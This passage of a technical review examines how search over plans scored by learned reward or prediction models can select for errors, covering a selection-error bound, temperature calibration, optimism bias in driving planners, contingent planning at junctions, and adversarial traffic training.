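| Hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 simulated labels | 898 (10/10) | 707 (18/20) | 504 (11/20) | 1,090 (10/10) |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 (10/10) | 851 (20/20) | 216 (0/20) | 1,090 (10/10) |
| Plate, 500 simulated labels | 1,111 (10/10) | 950 (20/20) | 436 (15/20) | 1,139 (10/10) |

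In every row, hard search with the learned scorer did worse than both gentle search and the cloned policy that supplied the proposals. With human labels, hard search never opened the drawer, though the cloned policy opened it every time. As a control, hard search with a perfect scorer, which uses the true reward, beat the cloned policy on the HalfCheetah, drawer and plate tasks, so searching hard isn't harmful in itself on those tasks.

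In Hopper, by contrast, harder search lowered the return even with the perfect scorer, from 575 to 396, because the robot usually fell over before the end of the episode and a 20-step plan can't account for a later fall. The drop was smaller with the learned scorer, so the Hopper result is no evidence that the search picked out scoring errors.

Search helped in some cases. On a window-opening task, the return rose from 295 without search to between 375 and 392 with hard search, depending on the number of labels. With 2,000 simulated labels instead of 500, harder search began to help on the drawer task, raising the return from 899 to 948, but on the plate task it still cut the return from 977 to 319.

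The result held when the planner simulated its plans with a learned model of the robot's movements instead of exact physics. Harder search still helped with the perfect scorer, but with the learned scorer it lowered the return from 377 to 255 on HalfCheetah and from 842 to 650 on the drawer task. With a scorer that judged camera images, the planner opened the drawer in 1 of 10 runs.

The human labels were the most accurate but gave the worst planner. Bakshi and Bose traced the problem to the 55 pairs that the labeller had called ties. When they ordered all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, and it did equally well when they dropped 55 pairs at random. When they dropped the 55 ties instead, hard search never opened the drawer, even with every remaining pair in the true order. The planner compares 256 small variations on one plan, so it has to rank similar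 plans correctly, and people find those comparisons hard.

For the same reason, the usual accuracy check did not reveal the problem. The 500-label drawer scorer ranked 88 per cent of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns on the planner's proposals. The Hopper scorer looked useless on the labelled data, with a per-step correlation of 0.08, but reached 0.66 on the proposals.

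### A bound on what selection can cost

Bakshi and Bose prove a limit on how far a search can mislead the planner in a given state. Let J_i be the true return of proposal i, Ĵ_i its score and e_i = Ĵ_i − J_i the error. The planner gives each of the N proposals a probability p_i. The ratio of p_i to an equal share, 1/N, is w_i = N·p_i, so the w_i average 1.

The true gain Δ from searching is the average true return under the planner's weights minus the average under equal weights:

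Δ = (1/N) Σ (w_i − 1) J_i

The predicted gain Δ̂ has the same form, with Ĵ_i in place of J_i. Subtracting one from the other leaves only the errors:

Δ̂ − Δ = (1/N) Σ (w_i − 1) e_i = (1/N) Σ (w_i − 1)(e_i − ē)

Here ē is the average error. Subtracting it changes nothing because the terms w_i − 1 sum to zero, which also means that an error shared by all proposals does no harm. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is never larger in size than the product of the two root-mean-square values. Therefore

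|Δ̂ − Δ| ≤ s·σ_e

where σ_e is the standard deviation of the error across the proposals and s = √((1/N) Σ (w_i − 1)²) measures how far the search has moved from equal weights. Statisticians call s² the χ² divergence. No smaller bound holds, because the two sides are equal when each plan's error is proportional to its extra weight w_i − 1.

If the planner spreads its weight evenly over the best k of N plans, s = √(N/k − 1). For the single best of 256 this is √255, or about 16. Suppose that the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The gain that the planner can guarantee is then the predicted gain minus 0.5·s:

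| Plans that share the weight | s | Predicted gain | Largest possible error | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best 128 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Best 64 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Best 32 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Best 1 | 16.0 | 2.8 | 8.0 | −5.2 |

A moderate search can guarantee a gain, but the hardest search gives no useful guarantee. The last row is very pessimistic because it assumes that nearly all the error is on the one plan the search picks. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, the optimiser's curse would inflate the top score by at most about 2.8 × 0.5 = 1.4 points.

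The bound also implies a condition that must hold before any search can guarantee an improvement. By the same inequality, the predicted gain is at most s times the standard deviation of the scores. If the errors may vary as much as the scores do, the possible error s·σ_e is at least as large as any predicted gain, so no choice of weights can guarantee an improvement. Since comparisons determine rewards only up to a scale and an offset, Bakshi and Bose also restate the condition without units, as a requirement that the planner can certify a gain only if scores and true returns are positively correlated over the proposals.

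The theorem covers a plan drawn from the weights in one state, but over an episode the robot executes averages, replans and reaches new states. On the drawer, the selection gains summed over an episode were −151 with 500 simulated labels and −373 with human labels, compared with +632 for the perfect scorer. Selected error therefore explains the drawer result well. On the plate, however, the selection gains stayed positive, and the loss came from what happened beyond the 20 simulated steps. Bakshi and Bose suggest that the planner there kept pursuing plans that looked good when it chose them but worse when it replanned, though they call this an interpretation, not a proven mechanism.

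Across temperatures, the true return on each task followed a single curve as a function of the distance moved, measured here by a related quantity, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. On the two walkers, the return rose and then fell, matching Karwowski and colleagues' description of Goodhart's law. On the drawer and plate tasks with 500 labels, it fell from the start, and on the window task it rose throughout. The starting slope on the drawer task became positive at about 1,200 labels.

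### Setting the temperature from the error

Based on the table above, a planner could choose the amount of search that gives the largest guaranteed gain. Bakshi and Bose show that the best weights for this purpose are w_i = max(0, (Ĵ_i − b)/λ), rather than exponential weights. A plan that scores below the cut-off b gets no weight, and above b the weight rises linearly with the score. The best temperature satisfies λ·s = σ, where σ is the assumed spread of the error. The planner can check this from its own weights.

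It still needs an estimate of σ. A common approach is to train several scorers and measure how much they disagree, but scorers trained on the same labels share mistakes, and their disagreement understated the error by a factor of up to 2.8. Bakshi and Bose instead take 100 pairs of the planner's proposals, have an evaluator rank each pair, and calculate the share f that the scorer orders the same way. For normally distributed returns, the correlation is ρ = sin(π(f − ½)), and σ is √(1 − ρ²) times the spread of the scores. If the scorer matches the evaluator on 75 of the 100 pairs, ρ is 0.71 and σ is 0.71 times the spread. The planner doesn't search if the scorer matches the evaluator on 50 or fewer pairs.

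With pairs ranked by true return, the calibrated planner succeeded in all 50 runs in each of the three arm settings. It averaged 840 on the drawer with simulated labels and 959 on the plate, far above standard hard search's 504 and 436. With the human-label scorer, it did not search and scored 852. It scored below the cloned policy in all three arm settings and on HalfCheetah (357), and beat it only on Hopper (539 against 502). On these tasks the method helps mostly by preventing bad searches, which an engineer with a good cloned policy could also do by not searching.

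A deployed robot has no access to true returns, so a person would have to rank the pairs. Random mistakes by that person lower agreement with the scorer and make the planner more cautious, but mistakes that the person shares with the scorer raise agreement and make the planner rely too heavily on its scores. When the author whose labels had trained the drawer scorer also ranked the 100 pairs, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other author's rankings, it opened in all 10. Both had called about 70 per cent of the pairs ties, which left only the clearer cases and made the scorer look better than it was. A statistical correction for ties raised the result with the first author's rankings to 10 of 10, but it cannot reveal a bias that the evaluator and the scorer share.

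Labelling clips of the planner's own behaviour helped most. Bakshi and Bose spent half of a 500-label budget on such clips, which raised hard search's result on the drawer task from 504 to 834. When they also lowered each score by the disagreement among five scorers, the result rose to 975, above the cloned policy's 898.

### An earlier stopping rule

In 2023, Karwowski and colleagues had proposed a geometric way to limit search when the reward function is wrong. For each policy, they list how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. This list is a point in a space with many dimensions. The policy's return is the sum of the entries, each weighted by its reward, so a reward function is a direction in the space. The points that some policy can reach form a polytope, a solid with flat faces.

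An agent that starts inside the polytope improves its proxy by moving in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true return rises too. When the agent reaches a face, it can only move along that face, and the true return may then fall. A fall is more likely when the two rewards are far apart, and later in the search, when the faces leave less room to improve the proxy.

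Their rule stops the search when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector, where θ is the largest angle believed possible between the proxy and true reward. In their experiments, the rule prevented every drop in true reward. It also stopped many searches that would have continued to help, and on average this lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the true reward, depending on the type of environment. If the assumed θ is too small, the rule may give no protection.

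Both this rule and the calibrated temperature need an outside estimate of how wrong the proxy is. But the geometric proof assumes that only the reward is wrong, not the polytope of reachable points. A planner that wrongly predicts what people will do is mistaken about which points it can reach, so the proof doesn't cover it.

### Why a longer horizon gives errors more to work with

The MPPI experiments used a fixed horizon. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) examines how a longer horizon can itself make a search pick out more error. The planner in that paper knows the rewards but estimates from data how actions change the state. It finds the best policy for this estimated model using a planning discount factor γ, which may be lower than the factor γ_eval that defines the true objective. The effective horizon is roughly 1/(1−γ)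 steps, so a lower γ shortens it.

If γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters, so errors in the model cannot change the best policy. As γ rises, the choice of policy depends more on the model's predictions. Jiang and colleagues define Π_γ as the set of policies that are optimal under at least one possible transition model, for fixed rewards. They prove that no policy leaves this set as γ rises. Without ties in the immediate rewards, the set contains one policy at γ = 0. If the best available reward isn't the same in every state, then for γ close enough to 1 the set contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) of the |A|^|S| possible policies, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is at least 256 of 1,024.

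Any policy that is optimal for γ = 0.5 under some model is also optimal for γ = 0.9 under a slower version of that model. In the slower version, nothing moves at each step with probability 8/9, and otherwise the world changes as it did before. Every policy's value for γ = 0.9 in the slower model is exactly five times its value for γ = 0.5 in the original, so the policies keep the same ranking.

A model estimated from little data can thus make more wrong policies look best when the horizon is long. This resembles overfitting, in which a flexible curve follows the noise in its data. The resulting bound on the planning loss holds with probability 1 − δ:

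loss ≤ R_max (γ_eval − γ)/((1−γ_eval)(1−γ)) + (2R_max/(1−γ)²) √(log(2|S||A||Π_γ|/δ)/(2n))

R_max is the highest reward, and n is the number of observations for each action in each state. The first term is the loss from planning too short-sightedly, and it shrinks as γ approaches γ_eval. The second is the loss from using an estimated model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data.

Only the factor |Π_γ| in this formula comes from selection, and its effect is small. With 10 states, 2 actions and δ = 0.05, growing the set from 1 policy to all 1,024 multiplies the second term by about 1.4. Raising γ from 0 to 0.99 multiplies the factor 1/(1−γ)² by 10,000, and that factor applies even to a policy fixed in advance. Errors that build up over the horizon therefore raise this bound far more than the larger choice of policies does. The bound is also loose. With γ_eval = 0.99 and rewards of at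 most 1, no return exceeds 100, but at γ = 0.5 the first term alone is 98.

The experiments support the predicted pattern more directly. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds with 10 states and 2 actions, and estimated models of each from 5, 10, 20 or 50 short recordings. The true objective used a discount factor of γ_eval = 0.99. Averaged over the worlds, the best discount factor for planning was clearly below 0.99 for every amount of data, and it rose as the data increased. No single value worked well for every amount. Cross-validation, which estimates a model from part of the data and tests the resulting policy on the rest, came close to the best fixed value at each data size.

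The same pattern appeared in a larger problem, where a tree search had an accurate simulator but could sample only a limited number of action sequences. An intermediate depth worked best, and this best depth increased as the number of sequences rose from 5,000 to 100,000. These experiments show that a shorter horizon can help when the model is poor. Because they varied the horizon and not the search strength, they don't show how much of the benefit comes from the search picking out less error.

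### When the forecast is wrong instead of the reward

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, studied something closer to the case of wrong forecasts. Their simulated robots plan with a world model, which predicts a compressed version of the camera image that a series of actions will produce. The planner looks for the actions whose predicted result is closest to an image of the goal. The researchers tested two world models on PushT, where a disc pushes a T-shaped block into position, and on Metaworld, a set of tasks for a robot arm.

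On Metaworld, the measure of closeness to the goal worked well, but the forecasts it was applied to were inaccurate. The measure separated successes from failures with a score of 0.94 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) when applied to the images the robot really reached, but scored 0.54 when applied to the forecast images. One model's top-scoring plan failed in 68 of 112 tasks, and in all 68 the real result was further from the goal than predicted, typically by a factor of 2.3.

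They then made the search four times larger. On PushT, where the forecasts were good, the number of tasks solved out of 96 rose from 62 to 70 with one model and from 68 to 70 with the other. On Metaworld, the extra search was mostly wasted but did no clear harm. It found plans with a better predicted result in 108 of 112 tasks, but the number solved went from 45 to 43 with one model and from 27 to 34 with the other, a rise that could easily be chance. In a separate test, they kept the set of plans fixed and let one of the models choose among more of them. On the Metaworld tasks where it ranked plans worst, its success rate fell from 42 to 32 per cent when it could choose among up to 30 plans.

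Limiting the search helped on Metaworld. Jia and colleagues took the 30 recorded action sequences that best matched the robot's current and desired hand positions, and had the robot carry out their average without using the model. This solved 127 of 168 new tasks, compared with at most 87 when a model chose among the same 30 sequences. Without the desired hand position, the averaging method solved only 13 tasks.

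These experiments involve no people, so applying them to predicted human actions is an inference. The bound |Δ̂ − Δ| ≤ s·σ_e still holds because its proof uses only the difference between predicted and true return, whatever its source. For a car at a junction, J_i would be the true average return of plan i, including the other driver's response to it. The threshold for searching also carries over, as does the rule for the best temperature if σ is known.

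How close the loss comes to the bound depends on how the forecast is wrong. Suppose the car compares 256 plans, of which half pull out and half wait, and it wrongly predicts that the other driver will slow down. This one error makes it overrate every plan that pulls out by 2 points, so σ_e is 1. A planner that spreads its weight over all the plans that pull out has s = 1 and overestimates its gain by 1 point, exactly the limit. If it searches harder and picks just one of them, s rises to 16, but the overestimate stays at 1 point because all of these plans share the same error.

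Suppose the model scores only 4 of the 256 plans too high, by 100 points each, because it wrongly predicts that the driver will brake in time to avoid a crash. Here σ_e is 12.4. A search that settles on those four plans has s = 7.9 and overestimates its gain by 98 points, which is again the limit. A gentle search would give them little weight. Limiting search strength therefore protects a car against rare, large errors in the forecast but does little against a mistake about the other driver that affects half the plans.

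Other results about wrong rewards are harder to extend to wrong models. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another under the model but lower in reality. The paper proves that this is almost unavoidable when the set of policies is large. Earlier work had shown the same for wrong rewards, but models required a new proof. For small sets of policies, some conditions rule out the problem for rewards, but these have no counterpart for models.

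Neither Bakshi and Bose nor Jia and colleagues measured σ_e for a model of human behaviour, or the true return of a planner among people at different search strengths. Both are hard to measure. A robot arm in a simulator can try two plans from the same starting point, but a car on a road carries out only one plan, and nobody sees how the driver would have responded to the other 255. An engineer can simulate the driver's responses instead, but if the simulated driver is built from the same recordings as the prediction model, the two may share mistakes, and the calibration will then make the forecasts look better than they are.

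## Simulated driving: planners that count on the other driver giving way

A forecast of another driver's behaviour often includes several possible responses, which the planner has to combine into a single score for each plan. It can use the average, worst or best result. Suppose that turning left at once is worth 10 if the oncoming driver gives way and −100 if he doesn't, while waiting is worth 5. If he gives way half the time, turning is worth −45 on average, so the car should wait. Turning is the better choice only if he gives way more than about 95 per cent of the time. A planner that uses the best possible result scores turning at 10 and turns, even if drivers rarely give way.

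Few engineers would choose that rule deliberately, but it can enter a planner unnoticed when the planner searches over complete traffic scenes, because the other driver's movements are then variables just like the car's own. Two groups of researchers tested such planners in simulation in 2021 and 2022.

### Sequence models and lucky futures

Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, studied planners built on transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models. These planners learn from recorded driving, which they treat much like text, as a single sequence of states, actions and rewards. The sequence includes both the car's actions and everyone else's behaviour, although the car controls only its own actions.

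Decision Transformer, an earlier sequence model, takes a target return as input and outputs the action most likely to lead to it. Trajectory Transformer, also earlier, predicts whole futures and looks for a good one by beam search, which extends several candidate sequences step by step and keeps those with the highest predicted return.

Villaflor and colleagues illustrate the flaw in both models with a five-state example. From the starting state, one action leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or −10, so it earns 0 on average. The other leads to a state worth 6 or 4 and earns 5 on average. Suppose both models have learned from an agent that chose at random. Trajectory Transformer predicts all four outcomes correctly, but its beam search ranks the sequence that ends with 10 highest, so it takes the action that earns 0 on average.

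Decision Transformer makes the same choice if its target is 10, the highest return in the data, because only that action ever produced a 10. By Bayes' rule,

P(action | return) ∝ P(return | action) × P(action)

This quantity measures how strongly a return indicates an action, not what return the action usually produces. A target of −10 would lead to the same action as a target of 10.

Villaflor and colleagues call this preference for lucky futures optimism bias. The error comes from selection and can arise even when the forecast is correct. In the optimiser's curse, the planner picks the plan whose score has the most favourable error. Here it picks the future with the most favourable chance event and treats that event as part of its plan. If an oncoming driver gives way 5 per cent of the time, a planner that samples 10 futures has a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one in which the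 driver gives way. With 100 futures, the chance is 99.4 per cent. Sampling more futures therefore makes the best case more misleading, even though it would make an average more accurate.

The same bias can occur outside driving and with newer models. *Cost-Aware Diffusion Active Search* (2026) describes it in robots that plan where to look for objects. Earlier planners of this kind produced the robot's actions together with the states that would follow, using a diffusion model, which generates samples by gradually removing noise. The paper's method instead trains one model to generate only the actions, given what the robot believes, and a second model to estimate their return.

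### A car behind a leader that may brake

To test for the bias in driving, Villaflor and colleagues simulated a car that follows another vehicle along a straight road for ten seconds. In half of the runs, the leading vehicle brakes hard at the last possible moment and stops just before the 70-metre mark. In the other half, it speeds up immediately. The following car can't tell beforehand which will happen. It is rewarded for the distance it travels and loses 100 points if it crashes. The training data came from simple car-following controllers, some of which were aggressive enough to crash.

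When Decision Transformer was given the highest return in the data as its target, it crashed every time the leader braked. It never crashed when the target was the best controller's average return, but it didn't take full advantage of the runs in which the leader sped away. A hand-tuned target worked better than either, but Villaflor and colleagues found its value arbitrary and expect such targets to be hard to set for more complex traffic.

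The researchers used Trajectory Transformer to test the effect of search strength. With its default settings, which filter out improbable continuations, it never crashed and performed about as well as a model that imitated the data. The researchers then relaxed the filter to let the search consider less likely futures. The car crashed in 8.3 per cent of runs, or about one in six of those in which the leader braked, because the planner sometimes picked a future where both vehicles continued at top speed. Its average return still rose from 58.8 to 67.3. The harder search caused crashes without lowering the true objective as the researchers had defined it, so this result is not a complete case of Goodhart's law.

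Their remedy, SPLT Transformer, learns two separate models. A policy model generates different ways for the car to drive, such as following closely or keeping its distance. A world model generates different ways for the surrounding traffic to behave. Each model has a small set of switches, at most four with two positions each, which gives up to 16 driving styles and 16 traffic behaviours. The planner simulates all 256 combinations and chooses

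max over i of (min over j of R̂_ij)

where R̂_ij is the predicted return of driving style i with traffic behaviour j. It thus picks the style with the best worst case. Because the switches keep their positions for the whole forecast, the number of combinations doesn't grow with the lookahead length.

Villaflor and colleagues also compared the methods in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. For the NoCrash test, each method learned from dense traffic in one simulated town and drove 25 routes in another. The Leaderboard test includes lane changes and motorway driving, and its score combines route completion, collisions and traffic violations. All figures below are averages over three training runs.

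| Method | Following task: return | Following task: success | NoCrash: success | Leaderboard: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the data | 58.0 | 100% | 95.3% | 51.7 |
| Decision Transformer, highest return as target | 28.5 | 50% | 92.0% | 63.4 |
| Decision Transformer, hand-tuned target | 73.4 | 100% | 96.0% | 70.4 |
| Trajectory Transformer | 58.8 | 100% | 89.0% | 55.7 |
| SPLT Transformer (worst case) | 78.5 | 100% | 96.3% | 68.5 |
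| Implicit Q-learning | not tested | not tested | 99.0% | 66.5 |
| Best controller behind the data | 78.6 | 100% | 100% | 70.1 |

In the car-following task, the worst-case search earned almost as much reward as the best controller. The CARLA results are less clear. On the NoCrash benchmark, Trajectory Transformer succeeded less often than imitation learning. Villaflor and colleagues suspect that optimism caused the extra collisions and violations, but they didn't test this separately. SPLT Transformer beat imitation learning by only one percentage point, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points between training runs. Implicit Q-learning, which learns cautious value estimates and doesn't search, did better than both.

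On Leaderboard, imitation had the most collisions, 4.6 per kilometre, although it doesn't favour lucky futures. Decision Transformer with the highest return as its target had only 1.7, slightly fewer than SPLT Transformer's 1.9. So optimism can't be the main cause of collisions in that test. The car-following task is much better evidence for the mechanism, because the researchers controlled what the lead car did and could see which future the planner had picked.

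### The unprotected left turn

*Contingencies from Observations* (Rhinehart, He and colleagues, 2021) examines a car waiting to turn left at a junction, where the oncoming driver has the right of way but may yield if the car edges forward. The best plan is to enter the junction, watch what the other driver does, and then either complete the turn or let them pass. This is a contingent plan, because the car's later actions depend on what it sees.

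The researchers compared this plan with two kinds of plan that fix the car's path in advance. All three use a learned model of how both cars move. In slightly simplified notation, they score a pair of paths, x_r for the robot car and x_h for the human driver, as

S(x_r, x_h) = log q(x_r, x_h) − ½‖x_r(T) − g‖² + log δ(x_r, x_h)

Here q is the probability density that the model gives to the two paths together, x_r(T) is the car's final position and g is its destination. The factor δ is 1 if the paths meet constraints such as keeping a safe distance, and 0 if they don't, so a violation makes the score minus infinity (in practice, a large negative number). The planners differ in how they use this score:

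- joint planner: choose x_r and x_h to maximise S(x_r, x_h)
- fixed-path planner: choose x_r to maximise the average of S(x_r, x_h) over the predicted x_h
- contingent planner: choose a policy π to maximise the average of S(x_r, x_h) over the predicted x_h, where x_r follows from π and the driver's moves so far

The joint planner chooses a path for the human driver as well as its own. The likelihood of the scene is only one term in its score. A scene that is 100 times less likely loses log 100 = 4.6 points, while a plan that stops 10 metres short of the destination loses 50 points if the model measures positions in metres. The planner will therefore rely on the other driver giving way, even when that is unlikely, if this lets the car reach its destination within the eight seconds the planner simulates. Rhinehart and colleagues call this planner overconfident.

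They call the fixed-path planner underconfident. It averages over the other driver's possible paths but ignores how the car's own movement affects them. It also has to commit to one path for all of them. No single path through the junction is both quick and safe when the other driver might not yield, so the car waits outside the junction until he has passed.

The contingent planner uses a model that generates each car's next position from both cars' earlier positions and a random number. During planning, the planner chooses its own car's numbers, while the other driver's stay random. Each chosen number selects a reaction to whatever has happened so far, such as the most likely one, rather than a fixed position. A single list of numbers can therefore produce a turn if the other driver yields and a stop if he doesn't. In a simplified version with discrete moves, the researchers show that this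 scheme can't represent every contingent plan, because it can't combine the most likely reaction to one event with the second most likely reaction to another.

Rhinehart and colleagues tested the planners in CARLA on left turns, overtaking a car that might speed up to prevent it, and right turns into a lane where another car might not yield. For each scenario, they trained at one location and ran each planner 10 times at each of three new locations. The table shows the number of runs, out of 30, in which the car reached its goal as quickly as an expert and without a near-collision. The number in brackets is how often it reached the goal at all.

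| Planner | Left turn | Overtaking | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the other car | 16 (30) | 8 (10) | 2 (15) |
| Fixed path | 0 (30) | 0 (30) | 0 (30) |
| Joint | 9 (30) | 12 (29) | 9 (23) |
| Joint, with an older prediction model | 9 (30) | 9 (16) | 9 (9) |
| Contingent | 28 (29) | 27 (27) | 27 (27) |

The joint planner had a near-collision every time the other car failed to yield. The fixed-path planner always reached its goal but never as fast as an expert. Over all three scenarios, the contingent planner matched the expert in 82 of 90 runs, and the joint planner did so in 30. The contingent planner failed to arrive in 7 runs, so the fixed-path planner, which always waited, was the most reliable at reaching its goal.

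The joint and contingent planners used the same trained model with the same lookahead length, so accumulated error in the forecasts can't explain the gap between them. They differ in whether the planner chooses the other driver's response or averages over it.

The experiment was also easier than real traffic. Each scene contained only two cars, and a script controlled the "human" one. The training data came from hand-written policies designed to produce every outcome of these scenarios, including failures to yield. On a real road, a contingent planner would have to learn from recordings how drivers respond when a car edges forward, and it could mistake correlation for cause.

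### Optimism with a perfect forecast

A better prediction model would not have fixed the joint planner's overconfidence. In an appendix about the older prediction model, Rhinehart and colleagues explain that a planner becomes overconfident, even with perfect predictions, if it considers every combination of its own predicted paths and the other driver's.

The reason is the order in which the planner averages and maximises. Let a be the car's first move, h the driver's response and b the car's second move, with a return of R(a, b, h). Then

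max_{a,b} E_h[R] ≤ max_a E_h[max_b R] ≤ max_{a,b,h} R

where E_h is the average over the driver's responses, which may depend on a. The left side is the value of the best fixed plan. The middle is the value of the best contingent plan, which chooses b after seeing h. It can't be lower, because a contingent plan may always ignore what it sees. Rhinehart and colleagues use this comparison to justify contingent planning. The right side is the joint planner's score. If the forecast is accurate, a car can really earn the first two amounts on average, but it can earn the third only if the driver happens to respond as the planner wishes.

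In the example at the start of this section, the car could also creep forward, losing 1 point, and then turn if the driver gives way or wait if he doesn't. This plan scores 9 if he gives way and 4 if he doesn't, so it averages 6.5 if he gives way half the time. The best fixed plan, waiting, scores 5, while the joint planner predicts 10 and averages −45. Creeping forward is the best of the three plans whenever the driver gives way in between 20 and 99 per cent of cases, so the car doesn't need a precise estimate of that probability. A better estimate wouldn't change what the joint planner does, because it pulls out whether the probability is 5 or 95 per cent.

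*Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025), which examines systems that learn prediction and planning together, also suggests that better forecasts may not improve the plan. In one scenario, a leading planner called DTPP gained nothing from a perfect forecast of how the other drivers would behave under a given plan, and the researchers saw similar behaviour in other learned planners. A planner can also fail to benefit from a good forecast because it considers too few manoeuvres, so this result doesn't show that those planners were optimistic.

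*CoPlanner* (2025), a later contingent planner, uses a diffusion model to generate a short first segment that all predicted futures share, followed by separate branches. The car drives the shared segment before committing to a branch. This design needs a fixed time for the branches to separate, whereas the planner of Rhinehart and colleagues can react at every step.

*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, separates passive from active planners. A passive planner takes the probabilities of other drivers' behaviour from an outside forecast and prepares a branch for each possible behaviour. An active planner also models how their behaviour depends on its own decisions. At the junction, both could prepare for a driver who yields and for one who doesn't, but only the active planner could choose to creep forward to find out whether the other driver will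 yield.

### The frozen robot

Planners that don't expect any cooperation have the opposite problem. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes how a mobile robot's planner in a dense crowd classifies every path forward as unsafe once the surroundings become complex enough, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours.

One apparent cause is uncertainty. If the robot predicts each person's path separately and gets no new measurements, the region where that person might be grows with every simulated step. After a few seconds the regions cover the whole room. Many researchers therefore tried to make the individual predictions more precise. But Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that a robot can freeze even when it knows everyone's future path. If several people walk towards it shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave no gap, because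 the predictions don't account for how people would respond to the robot by moving apart to let it through.

Trautman's solution was a model that forecasts the paths of the robot and the people together and gives more weight to combinations in which they avoid each other. The robot then follows its own path from this forecast. He tested the method in a 488-run study in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the best version performed about as well as people who steered the robot by remote control. A planner that didn't account for cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. In one run, that planner steered the robot into a wall to make way for people.

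Excessive caution can thus be dangerous as well as slow. The cafeteria robot succeeded by counting on other people to make room, much as the joint planner does. Whether this is safe depends on how often people make room and what happens when they don't. A pedestrian can step aside at the last moment, and a slow robot can stop. But an oncoming driver may not see the turning car in time, and the car may already be across the driver's lane.

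### What worst-case planning costs

The search in SPLT Transformer avoids optimism by assuming the least favourable response that the world model generates. In the five-state example, this leads to the right choice, because the better action has a worst case of 4 and the risky action has a worst case of −10. But if the risky action's possible rewards were 100 and 3, with an average of 51.5, the search would still choose the action whose possible rewards are 6 and 4.

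The rule does not weigh responses by their probability. If the world model includes a driver who never yields, the car at the junction plans for him even when only one driver in a thousand behaves that way. Like the fixed-path planner, it may then wait when almost any driver would have let it go. The result depends heavily on which responses the model generates. Villaflor and colleagues used at most 16 responses, which kept the worst case realistic enough for the car to drive nearly as fast as the best controller in the car-following task.

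Taking the minimum also selects for errors, but in the opposite direction to the optimiser's curse, so a plan's worst case usually looks worse than it is. Rhinehart and colleagues had a related problem with a worst-case planner they built on the older prediction model. It was so sensitive to forecast errors that it often steered the car into situations unlike the training data, and they left it out of their results.

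With a contingent plan, the car gives up less by being cautious, because it can prepare for a driver who doesn't yield without assuming that he won't. The driving styles in SPLT Transformer already work this way to some extent. They react to the predicted traffic at each step, so the car can keep moving as long as it could still brake.

### Training against adversarial traffic

Newer work puts difficult drivers into the training data instead of searching for the worst case on the road. *World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei et al., 2026) starts with Plan-R1, a learned planner that generates a car's path one short movement at a time. Its world model generates the surrounding traffic's movements in the same way. The planner chooses only its own car's movements, so it can't choose a convenient response for another driver as the joint planner does. But the world model learned from ordinary traffic,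 where aggressive cut-ins and cars that block the way are rare, so the planner gets little practice with them.

In the first stage of their method, Nie and colleagues keep the planner fixed and turn the world model into an opponent. They add a label that sets whether a vehicle drives normally or attacks, and train the attackers to lower the planner's score. The method picks one main attacker for each scene and adds a second only if the pair is predicted to do more damage. It measures an attacker's contribution by switching that vehicle back to normal driving and simulating the scene again.

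In the second stage, the opponent stays fixed and the planner learns. It practises each scene with normal traffic, with one attacker and with two. For each attack, the method measures the planner's regret relative to the original planner under the same attack, and gives extra weight to the attack with the greater regret. This comparison prevents scenes that no car could handle from dominating the training. The method also penalises the planner for getting worse in normal traffic or moving too far from its original behaviour.

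The researchers tested the planner in closed loop on nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded driving, and on InterPlan, which contains rarer situations with more interaction. The table compares PDM-Closed, an older planner that follows hand-written rules, with the researchers' planner before and after training. All scores are out of 100.

| Test | Before training | After training | PDM-Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
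| nuPlan, hard scenes, other cars replay a recording | 77.45 | 80.05 | 65.08 |
| nuPlan, hard scenes, other cars react | 77.20 | 78.48 | 75.19 |
| nuPlan, random scenes, other cars replay a recording | 91.23 | 91.24 | 90.05 |
| nuPlan, random scenes, other cars react | 90.04 | 90.71 | 91.64 |
| InterPlan, full set | 56.64 | 58.74 | 69.64 |
| InterPlan10 | 40.95 | 45.92 | 41.81 |
| InterPlan-LongTail | 34.89 | 40.70 | 45.93 |

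Training helped most in the rare situations and didn't worsen performance on the random scenes. On the hard nuPlan scenes, the gain was larger when the other cars replayed a recording and so never gave way in response to the planner. This fits the idea that the trained planner relies less on other drivers giving way, though Nie and colleagues didn't measure this directly. The rule-based planner still performs much better than the trained one on the full InterPlan set and on its hardest part.

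The adversarial model also served as the surrounding traffic in a separate test of seven planners. Every planner scored lower than in normal simulated traffic, and the average fell from 70.24 to 67.46. The original Plan-R1 lost 4.15 points and the trained version lost 3.14. PDM-Closed lost only 1.25, but it started from a much lower score.

In that test, the trained planner avoided more collisions but covered less ground in normal simulated traffic, where nobody was attacking it. Training raised its collision score from 89.15 to 93.38, where higher is safer, and lowered its progress score from 87.93 to 83.60.

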